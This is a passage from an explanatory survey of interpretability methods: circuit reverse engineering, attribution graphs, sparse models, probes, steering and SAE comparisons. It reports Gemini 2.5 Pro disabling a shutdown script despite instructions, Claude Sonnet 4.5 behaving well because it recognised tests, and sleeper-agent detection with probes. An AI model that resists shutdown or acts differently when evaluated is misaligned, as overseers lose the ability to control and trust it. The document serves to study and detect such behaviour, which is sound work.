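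Even a complete set of these experiments only identifies which components and connections matter on certain prompts. To recover the algorithm, researchers also have to work out what each component computes.

### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) fully reverse-engineered a small transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and its training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number is a separate token, so nothing in the input indicates that 50 comes after 49.

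The algorithm the network learned works like adding hours on a clock. If it is 9 o'clock and 5 hours pass, the hand ends up at 2, and nobody has to subtract 12. The network places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The whole number $k$ is the *frequency*: counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle $k$ times. The embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, supplies the sine and cosine of each angle. If $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ are the angles of the two inputs, the attention and MLP layers combine these values into the sine and cosine of the summed angle:

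$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

The output weights then turn this angle back by the angle $\gamma = w_k c$ of every possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

For a fixed $c$, $\cos\gamma$ and $\sin\gamma$ are constants, so the network can do this step with a weighted sum of values it already has. The result is 1 if $c$ is the right answer, because the remaining angle is then a whole number of turns, and less than 1 for every other $c$.

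A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With frequency 14 and the inputs 100 and 50, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network widens the gap by adding the cosines for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4, because 45 scores poorly on frequencies 35 and 52.

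Nanda and colleagues found evidence that the network does this in its weights and activations, which they first noticed were periodic. When they split the embedding into waves of different frequencies, only six frequencies had a noticeable size, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of these five, approximate the matrix of weights from the MLP neurons to the logits, leaving a remainder under 0.55% of the matrix's size. The predicted sines and cosines of the summed angle explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations along these directions.

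Such patterns could still be a by-product of some other method, so the group also replaced and removed parts of the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance. Replacing the real activations with these formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. This resembles the harder test that Gao favours for language models. Keeping only the MLP activity along the ten directions halved the loss. Removing only that activity raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

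A sum of five cosines leaves 5% of the variance in the logits unexplained, and 79 neurons don't fit the single-frequency formula well. But when Nanda and colleagues computed the test loss from the five cosines instead of the real logits, it fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$, so the unexplained part of the logits was not helping the network to add.

So complete or nearly complete reverse engineering is possible, at least for a network that does one thing. It took a lot of manual work, and the result may not apply to other networks that solve the same problem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes follow-up work in which changing the training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms.

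### Watching a mechanism form

Networks that learn modular addition often show *grokking*, a long delay between fitting the training data and generalising to new data. In this case, training accuracy soon reached 100%, but accuracy on new pairs stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to nearly 100%. From these accuracies alone, the network seems to have learned the method at that point.

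Nanda and colleagues knew what the finished mechanism looked like, so they could search for it in earlier versions of the network, using two measures. For the *restricted loss*, they removed everything from the logits except the five key frequencies and a constant, then measured the loss. For the *excluded loss*, they removed only the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. Removing these frequencies does little harm if the network has memorised the pairs, but raises the loss if it uses the circular method.

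| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | still high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the network replaces one way of solving the training pairs with another, but the ordinary training and test losses hardly change. The sudden improvement comes later, during cleanup. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to interference from the memorised answers, which add noise that hampers the general method until training removes them. The removal depends on weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training and so favours the circular method, because it needs smaller weights. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation,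 these networks didn't grok.

*Developmental interpretability* studies how mechanisms arise during training. Barez and colleagues count it among six research orientations in the field. The order of events in training can help researchers identify a mechanism. In 2022, for example, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that induction heads form in a short period early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens. Tracking a mechanism might also give developers a warning if it forms well before the model's behaviour changes, and they could then intervene in the training.

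For now, the modular addition case supports that hope only weakly. Nanda and colleagues had to finish the reverse engineering before they could define their measures, because they needed to know which five frequencies to track. A developer who wants a warning about a dangerous capability doesn't have the finished mechanism yet. The group also concedes that its measures don't predict when the jump will come. Theorists have made some progress in explaining why particular frequencies emerge. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies two-layer networks and attributes this to a lottery ticket mechanism, in which random starting weights already favour some parts of a network and training then strengthens those parts.

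### Attribution graphs

Nobody could take a commercial language model apart by hand in this way. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a partly automated method for tracing how a model arrives at a particular token. They build a more readable stand-in for the model, called a *replacement model*, and draw the computation as a graph.

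The readable parts come from a *cross-layer transcoder*. Like an ordinary transcoder, it predicts the outputs of MLP blocks with sparse features, but each feature can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations and the predicted MLP output are

$$f^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_e^{\ell} x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_d^{\ell' \to \ell} f^{\ell'}$$

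Training minimizes the sum of the error in $\hat{y}^\ell$ at every layer and a penalty for active features. The cross-layer connections make the graphs much shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders contained a seven-step chain in which Copenhagen features activated other Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features in the first layer.

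The replacement model can run by itself, using the transcoder in place of all the MLP blocks and keeping the original attention heads. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement with the largest transcoder (10 million features) had the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. Small errors in early layers grow in later ones, so to study a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the transcoder's errors as *error nodes*. They also fix the rescaling factors and the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws from each earlier one, at their values from the original run. These changes guarantee that the output matches the original exactly, so the match doesn't show that the mechanism is the same.

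With those values fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $f_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all direct routes between them, including those through attention heads. Suppose the source has an activation of 3 and the weight is 0.5, so that the edge contributes 1.5. If two other edges contribute 2 and −1, the target receives 2.5, and it becomes active if this exceeds its threshold. The finished graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely output tokens.

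About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers have to prune the graph. They convert each node's incoming edges into shares that add up to 1, ignoring signs. To calculate a node's influence on the output, they multiply the shares along each path from the node to the output, then add up the results for all paths. For example, a "Texas" feature might supply 60% of the input to a "say Austin" feature, which supplies 50% of the input to the output. If "Texas" also supplies 10% of the output's input directly, its influence is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4. Cutting the nodes with little influence typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group features with related meanings by hand into *supernodes*.

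### From Dallas to Austin, and to Sacramento

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have done so in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have used a learned association directly between the two cities.

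The graph contained both routes. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote saying the name of a capital. The Texas and capital-name features together activated features that promote the word "Austin". In the other, direct edges ran from Dallas to Austin.

This claim was so far only about the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model by suppressing one supernode at a time. When they suppressed the Dallas supernode, the Texas features became less active, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" supernode, the model gave completions that weren't capitals.

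The researchers then replaced the intermediate step. They identified the features for California from a prompt about the state containing Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain by the direct association alone, because the word "Dallas" was still in the prompt. When they inserted features for places that aren't US states, they sometimes had to activate them more strongly to change the answer.

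The researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer during an intervention, which guarantees that effects on features before that layer agree with the graph. They therefore treat changes in the model's output as the strongest evidence. They also settled the labels and groupings before measuring the effects, which reduces the risk of fitting their explanation to the results.

The graphs can also contradict what researchers expect. The group thought that Haiku, when writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", would improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only at the end. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line had begun. Suppressing or replacing them there changed the last word, while the same intervention at other tokens had no effect. Olah's worry that researchers find what they look for applies less here.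 However, Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined.

Haiku's arithmetic looks much messier than the little transformer's, and no single short procedure describes it. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path that estimates the rough size of the answer and another that looks up the last digit, where numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers. Other researchers have found periodic representations of numbers in language models, which suggests something closer to the circular method. The two findings may partly describe the same computation in different terms.

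### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even in those they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

The most serious omission is how the model computes its attention patterns. The method fixes these patterns, so a graph can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the Aunt Sally sentence. The graph shows that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier in the text, but not how the induction head found the name, which older circuit methods could show. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how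 the model recognised 1945 as correct. An attention score depends on pairs of features, one at each of two positions, so a hundred active features at each position give 10,000 pairs to examine.

Error nodes are another gap. They feed into other nodes but nothing feeds into them, so any path that reaches one stops there. For Haiku's 30 million features, the normalised reconstruction error was about 22%. Errors are worst on unusual inputs. When Haiku refused a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is worrying because people who want to misuse a model often write strange prompts.

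The graphs also show only active features, but a model's behavior may depend on a feature being off. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are on by default, and familiar names suppress them. To find them, the researchers had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

More fundamentally, the replacement model may not compute things the same way as the original. If the original model does pass through all the steps in the Copenhagen chain, the shortened graph is wrong about them. Ameisen and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch by making matching changes in both models. One layer later, the effects were similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Individual steps in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than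 long chains, unless somebody has tested the chain by intervention, as with Dallas.

Each graph covers a single prompt. A general account would need the weights between features across all inputs, and these proved hard to read, largely because of interference from superposition. The group had some success within narrow areas such as two-digit addition. Other researchers can now look for further cases with the *circuit-tracer* software, which computes graphs for any model with trained transcoders and lets users test the graphs by intervention. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, presents replications and extensions by people from five organisations.

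### Networks trained to be readable

All these methods try to untangle a network after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the readable circuits found this way may partly reflect the tool used to find them. They instead trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After every training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many places or take part in many unrelated computations.

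The models learned to predict Python code. To compare them with ordinary, *dense* models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything outside it at its average value. They measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, each of which is one nonzero weight. At equal task performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models that were equally good at predicting code. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

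The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow completely. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Unlike an attribution graph, this account explains why the head attends where it does.

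Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. The average falls as a list gets longer, so a nested list with two opening brackets among 40 tokens has an average of 0.05, the same as a flat list with one among 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. A real explanation should allow this kind of prediction about new inputs. The model also wrongly closed a flat list with two brackets when they put unmatched brackets in a comment before it. Long nested lists fooled ordinary, dense models of similar ability too, which suggests that at least some mechanisms in sparse models exist in dense ones.

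A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both in training and in use. Making a model sparser makes it easier to read but less capable. Larger models do better on both counts, but the group has not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The group expects that sparse models will never match the best dense ones.

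They have therefore tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two at each layer. In one test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and carried the change across the bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. Both models were small, with four layers, and the group calls the results preliminary.

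It's also unclear how far the examples generalise. Gao and colleagues picked three circuits to interpret by hand because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The parts of the bracket circuit have hundreds of other connections to the rest of the network, so finding it without a specific task in mind would probably be hard. In more complex tasks, concepts are still spread across several nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which no amount of sparsity would fix.

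*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, tested whether people can interpret sparse models one weight at a time. It examined a sparse model trained on code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, but this was not true of the dense models. Since the zeros need no explanation, this accounts for a large part of the sparse networks. However, a weight can do different things in different circuits, so explaining many weights individually doesn't explain how they work together.

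## Task-driven interpretability: using whatever internal evidence helps

Neel Nanda, the first author of the modular addition study, leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind that no longer aims for complete reverse engineering. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he argued that researchers should tie their work to tasks they can score objectively on today's models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains the change in more detail. Progress on reverse engineering had disappointed the team, and most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour it now considered important, namely long reasoning and tool use by large models. The team doesn't rule out that complete reverse engineering is possible, but it thinks one more researcher will probably achieve more on a concrete safety problem than on reverse engineering. It also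 thinks people should judge reverse engineering by what it lets them do rather than by how closely a dictionary rebuilds activations.

### Starting from a problem

The team first chooses a *North Star*, an intermediate goal that would help make advanced AI safe. Since this goal usually concerns future models, the team also chooses a *proxy task*, a measurable stand-in that can be tested on current ones. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the North Star. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and build something more complicated only when those fail. They study the model to make progress toward the goal, and a partial understanding is often enough.

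The team's main example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction associated with being in a test, subtracted it from the model's activations, and saw the rate rise to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. However, disturbing a model's activations can itself cause bad behaviour, and Google DeepMind calls ruling this out a core difficulty. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it behave worse. The 8% is therefore good evidence that the original 0% was misleading, but only a rough estimate of how the model behaves outside tests.

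In another case, the team didn't need the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in an environment where asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished the problems. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's reasoning, which suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown came first, the model always complied.

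Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could do well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Lindsey's team explores freely first and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check, because choosing a task too early might keep researchers from finding anything unexpected. Google DeepMind also allows exploration but aims for promising results within two weeks.

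### Linear probes

A *linear probe* takes the dot product of an activation $h$ with a learned direction $w$, adds a bias and converts the result into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for examples with the property and close to 0 for the others. A simpler version needs no such training. The researcher averages the activations in each group and takes the *difference of means*,

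$$w = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}$$

then scores new activations by their dot product with $w$. Researchers often grade such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The two methods can find different directions. Suppose a property adds 1 to the first coordinate of an activation, while an unrelated disturbance either adds 1 to both coordinates or subtracts 1 from both.

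| Activation | Property present | Score with difference of means (1, 0) | Score with trained probe (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | yes | 2 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | yes | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | no | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | no | −1 | 0 |

The difference of means ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. The trained probe uses the second coordinate to cancel the disturbance and separates the groups perfectly, although that coordinate alone contains no information about the property.

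Some probes need very little data or computation. In a 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a *sleeper agent*, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. They computed a difference-of-means direction from a few exchanges in which the assistant answered yes or no to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. None of these examples contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour, yet the direction detected triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. But triggered and untriggered activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated them, so the result doesn't show that this direction was the model's representation of danger.

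A probe can also succeed by memorising. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy but learns random labels with 92% accuracy, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 97% is weak evidence about the network. A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 65% on the control task would be much better evidence.

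Even a highly selective probe may detect something that merely goes along with the property, as word frequency goes along with part of speech. And, as with $h_3$ in the sum network, it may read information that the network never uses. *Amnesic probing* tests for use by removing the component of the activation along the probe's direction:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

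If $h$ is (3, 4) and $w$ is (1, 0), removing the component of $h$ along $w$ leaves (0, 4), and the probe can no longer extract any information from it. If the model then performs worse on a related task, it probably used the removed information, unless the removal also damaged something else. Unchanged performance is only weak evidence that the model didn't use the information, as with other ablations.

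SAE features show the same gap between detection and use. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some features activated strongly when one particular name was the right answer. But the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly after Munigety ablated fifteen of these features, and the most selective features tended to have the weakest effects. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features activated as before but had much less influence on the output. This is one researcher's preprint on a small model, and the fifteen features explained only 31% of the variance in the activations, so ablating them left most of that variance in place.

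### Steering

To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to its activations during a run,

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

and compares the output with that of an ordinary run. The strength $\alpha$ matters a great deal. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, found that stronger steering made models worse at following instructions with every method they tried. A fair measurement therefore has to cover the quality of the answer as well as the presence of the desired concept.

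A direction that detects a property well may work badly for steering. In the example above, adding the difference of means to (1, 1) gives (2, 1), an ordinary activation with the property, but adding the trained probe's direction gives (2, 0), which no input produces. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, cite a related result from brain imaging as a reason to treat an SAE's decoder directions, rather than its encoder directions, as the features.

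Successful steering shows that pushing activations along a direction can change the output, but not that the network normally relies on that direction. Researchers need ablation or patching to show that.

### Model diffing

*Model diffing* compares two versions of a model, usually before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Researchers can run the same text $x$ through both versions and subtract the activations at the same layer and position:

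$$\Delta(x) = h_{\text{after}}(x) - h_{\text{before}}(x)$$

If researchers average the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations over many unrelated texts, changes specific to one text tend to cancel out, leaving the changes that fine-tuning made across all of them. They can then add this average to the original model's activations and see whether it reproduces the new behaviour. A change that appears only after a rare trigger would barely affect the average. To find it, researchers would have to compare the models on individual inputs, or train a crosscoder on both models and look for features that only one of them has. Both methods require some inputs that set off the behaviour.

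A comparison can also start from the outputs. In a project that Google DeepMind supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin wanted to know what a base model learns when developers train it to reason. At each token of the reasoning model's text, they measured how far the two models' predictions differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the reasoning model and the base model give to token $t$. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one of them "Wait". If the reasoning model gives "Wait" 50% and the base model gives it 1%, the divergence is about 1.6. If the base model gives it 45%, the divergence is only 0.005.

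Large differences were rare and occurred mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When the researchers supplied that word, the base model could continue fairly well, so they guessed that it could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. They tested this by letting the base model write and using the reasoning model only to determine when to apply a steering vector for backtracking. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which supports the guess but doesn't explain the remaining gap.

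### SAEs against simpler methods

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on whether SAEs helped with a practical task: detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. The team expected a classifier built from a few readable features to handle new kinds of prompts better than an ordinary linear probe, because the classifier would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

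The team used Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and 4,046 training prompts. Some of the harmful prompts contained *jailbreaks*, text designed to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Another 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and included jailbreaks that were not in the training set, as well as harmless requests with harmful wording, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

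The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, although the team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The SAEs also seemed to lose relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations, its AUROC was only 0.002 lower than the original probe's on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on new ones.

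The linear probe scored nearly perfectly, so the SAEs could at best have tied it. The team also couldn't tell whether the SAEs had failed to learn the right concept or whether "harmful intent" isn't a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAEs had already helped the linear probe, though. In an early version of the task, only the harmless prompts included questions, and the researchers noticed this because an SAE feature for question marks separated the two groups so well. They then cleaned up the data for both methods.

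*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could also uncover such accidental patterns. Their post about the same work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that SAE probes did not consistently beat the alternatives even under difficult conditions, and that better reconstruction may not mean better results on useful tasks. The two projects aren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda took part in both.

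AxBench covers many more concepts. Wu and colleagues took 500 feature labels from Neuronpedia for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, they collected 144 training examples, half of them written by a language model to include the concept. The test examples included deliberately difficult cases, such as texts that use a related word in another sense. To test steering, the researchers tried to make the models bring the concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent and relevant answer that lacks the concept gets 0.

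| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

These are averages over the four layers. The linear probe detects concepts about as well as the difference of means but steers less than half as well. Choosing SAE features by using labelled examples, rather than by their published labels, removes most of the SAEs' disadvantage in detection but doesn't improve their steering. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels account for at least part of the SAEs' results. Their new method, trained jointly to detect and steer, reached 0.543 in steering, so working with activations shows some promise. Telling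 the model what to write was still the best method on average.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly reversed the steering result. They labelled features with tags that users had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, kept only the best matches between features and tags, and chose a separate steering strength for each match. On several forums, the SAEs then steered about as well as the LoRA baseline in AxBench, though still not as well as prompting. When they used random features with Neuronpedia's labels, the results were similar to the original ones.

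This makes labelling a likely cause of the SAEs' poor steering scores, but the scores aren't directly comparable. The tags are simpler than many AxBench concepts, and prompting also scored higher on them, while the LoRA figure was measured on the original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, so their results show that some features steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for whatever concept a researcher needs.

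### The case for slower research

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes reverse engineering as a long-term bet that understanding will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance. On this view, asking for results within about ten years, as Google DeepMind does, rules out some of the most important work. Newton, for example, could hardly have explained what mechanics would be useful for before he had worked it out. A smaller example within the field is steering, which relies on the same idea as the word-vector arithmetic with "king" and "queen". Nobody developed that arithmetic for the purpose of auditing chatbots.

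Such examples show that slow basic research can eventually succeed, but not how often it does, because people forget the slow projects that failed. Google DeepMind replies that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, and that researchers take them faster when they have feedback on whether they are on the right track. It cites its own work on SAEs, in which the team spent months improving reconstruction but learned little about whether SAEs could make activations readable in general.

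Better evidence supports the worry that short-term tasks favour shallow tools, and some of it comes from AxBench. A classifier that only counts words, without looking inside the model, scored 0.914 at detection, well above the labelled SAE features and close to the best methods. A high score on this task therefore doesn't require much insight into a network. The harmful-intent probe worked on the new jailbreaks that the team tried, but nobody knows exactly what it detects, so it's hard to predict which future jailbreak would defeat it. Gao's warning about safety techniques that nobody understands applies to this probe.

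The negative results are strong evidence against using SAEs by default when researchers know what they are looking for and have labelled examples. They are weaker evidence against reverse engineering, since none of these tests covered how a model computes its answer. The ambitious side's most complete explanations are of small or specially trained networks, and those can't show that the approach will work on the models people use.

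A proxy task can also test understanding directly. For example, researchers can try to predict what an intervention will do or which inputs will fool a model. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that their sparse model would fail on long nested lists. Google DeepMind would still want a convincing reason to think that results from such a small model apply to large ones.

The team still uses SAEs to look for things it hasn't thought of. For example, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando came across features that respond to whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing while studying hallucinations. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer when it lacked the facts, or answer "I don't know" to an easy question.

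## Why predict a network's inputs and outputs from its activations

A linear probe can only find a property that a researcher chose in advance, and it needs labelled examples of that property. A sparse autoencoder needs no chosen property or labels, but it only learns to rebuild activations. A *learned predictor* is trained to predict the subject model's inputs, outputs or behaviour from its activations, and researchers then try to make what the predictor has learned readable. Jacob Steinhardt of the research lab Transluce argued for this approach in 2025 and called it scalable end-to-end interpretability.

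### From activations to a readable account

Activations sit between a network's input and its output, so an activation carries some information about the input and, if later layers use it, some about the output.

Researchers can check predictions of a network's inputs and outputs against the actual ones. Suppose a predictor takes an activation from the middle of a conversation and predicts that the model will refuse the request. Researchers can then see whether the model refuses, without having to judge what the activation meant. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, treat this as a natural training signal, since every run of the model being studied supplies examples with the correct answers.

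Labelled examples are much harder to get for a predictor that works from a network's weights than for one that works from its activations. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) wanted a model that could tell from a classifier's weights which class of images it had learned to recognise. To get labelled examples, he had to train 60,000 small classifiers, each on a known class. He notes that researchers wouldn't need the predictor if they already had the answers for the networks they care about. Each classifier also gave him only one example, whereas running a network on a page of text gives hundreds of activations at every layer.

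Producing examples takes little more than computing time, so researchers can use far more of them than people could ever label. Huang and colleagues trained a predictor on up to 144 million tokens of web text. Its loss fell steadily during training, but scores for how readable its internal concepts were began to level off beyond about 100 million tokens.

The next step in the argument is less secure, because a predictor may succeed without learning anything about what the activations encode. Ordinary text is fairly predictable, so a good language model can often guess the next words without any activations. A predictor that does use the network's internals may still rely on a shortcut. Atkinson tested for this by shuffling the neurons in some classifiers without moving the matching weights, which scrambles a classifier's behaviour but leaves the statistics of its weights much the same. His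 model's accuracy fell as he shuffled more layers, but it still picked the original class far more often than chance, so part of its success didn't depend on what the classifiers did.

Finally, researchers have to extract what the predictor has learned, since it is usually a large neural network and no more readable than the subject model. They can train it to answer questions in ordinary language, or force all the information it gets from the activations through a narrow channel that people can read. Predicting outputs would be pointless without this step, because the subject model's remaining layers already predict them perfectly.

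### How much the activations add

To find out how much a predictor gets from the activations, one can compare its loss with and without them. If a predictor gives the correct answer a probability of $q$, its loss is $-\log_2 q$ bits. That is 0 bits for certainty, 1 bit for a probability of a half and 2 bits for a quarter. The average loss is the *cross-entropy*. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the *usable information* that $A$ provides about $Y$ as the difference between two such averages:

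$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(A \to Y) = \min_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(Y)\right] - \min_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(Y \mid A)\right]$$

Here $A$ is the activation, $Y$ is what the predictor has to predict, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of predictors we consider, such as all linear probes or all language models of a certain size. The first term is the lowest average loss that predictors in the set can reach or approach without the activation, and the second is the lowest they can reach or approach with it.

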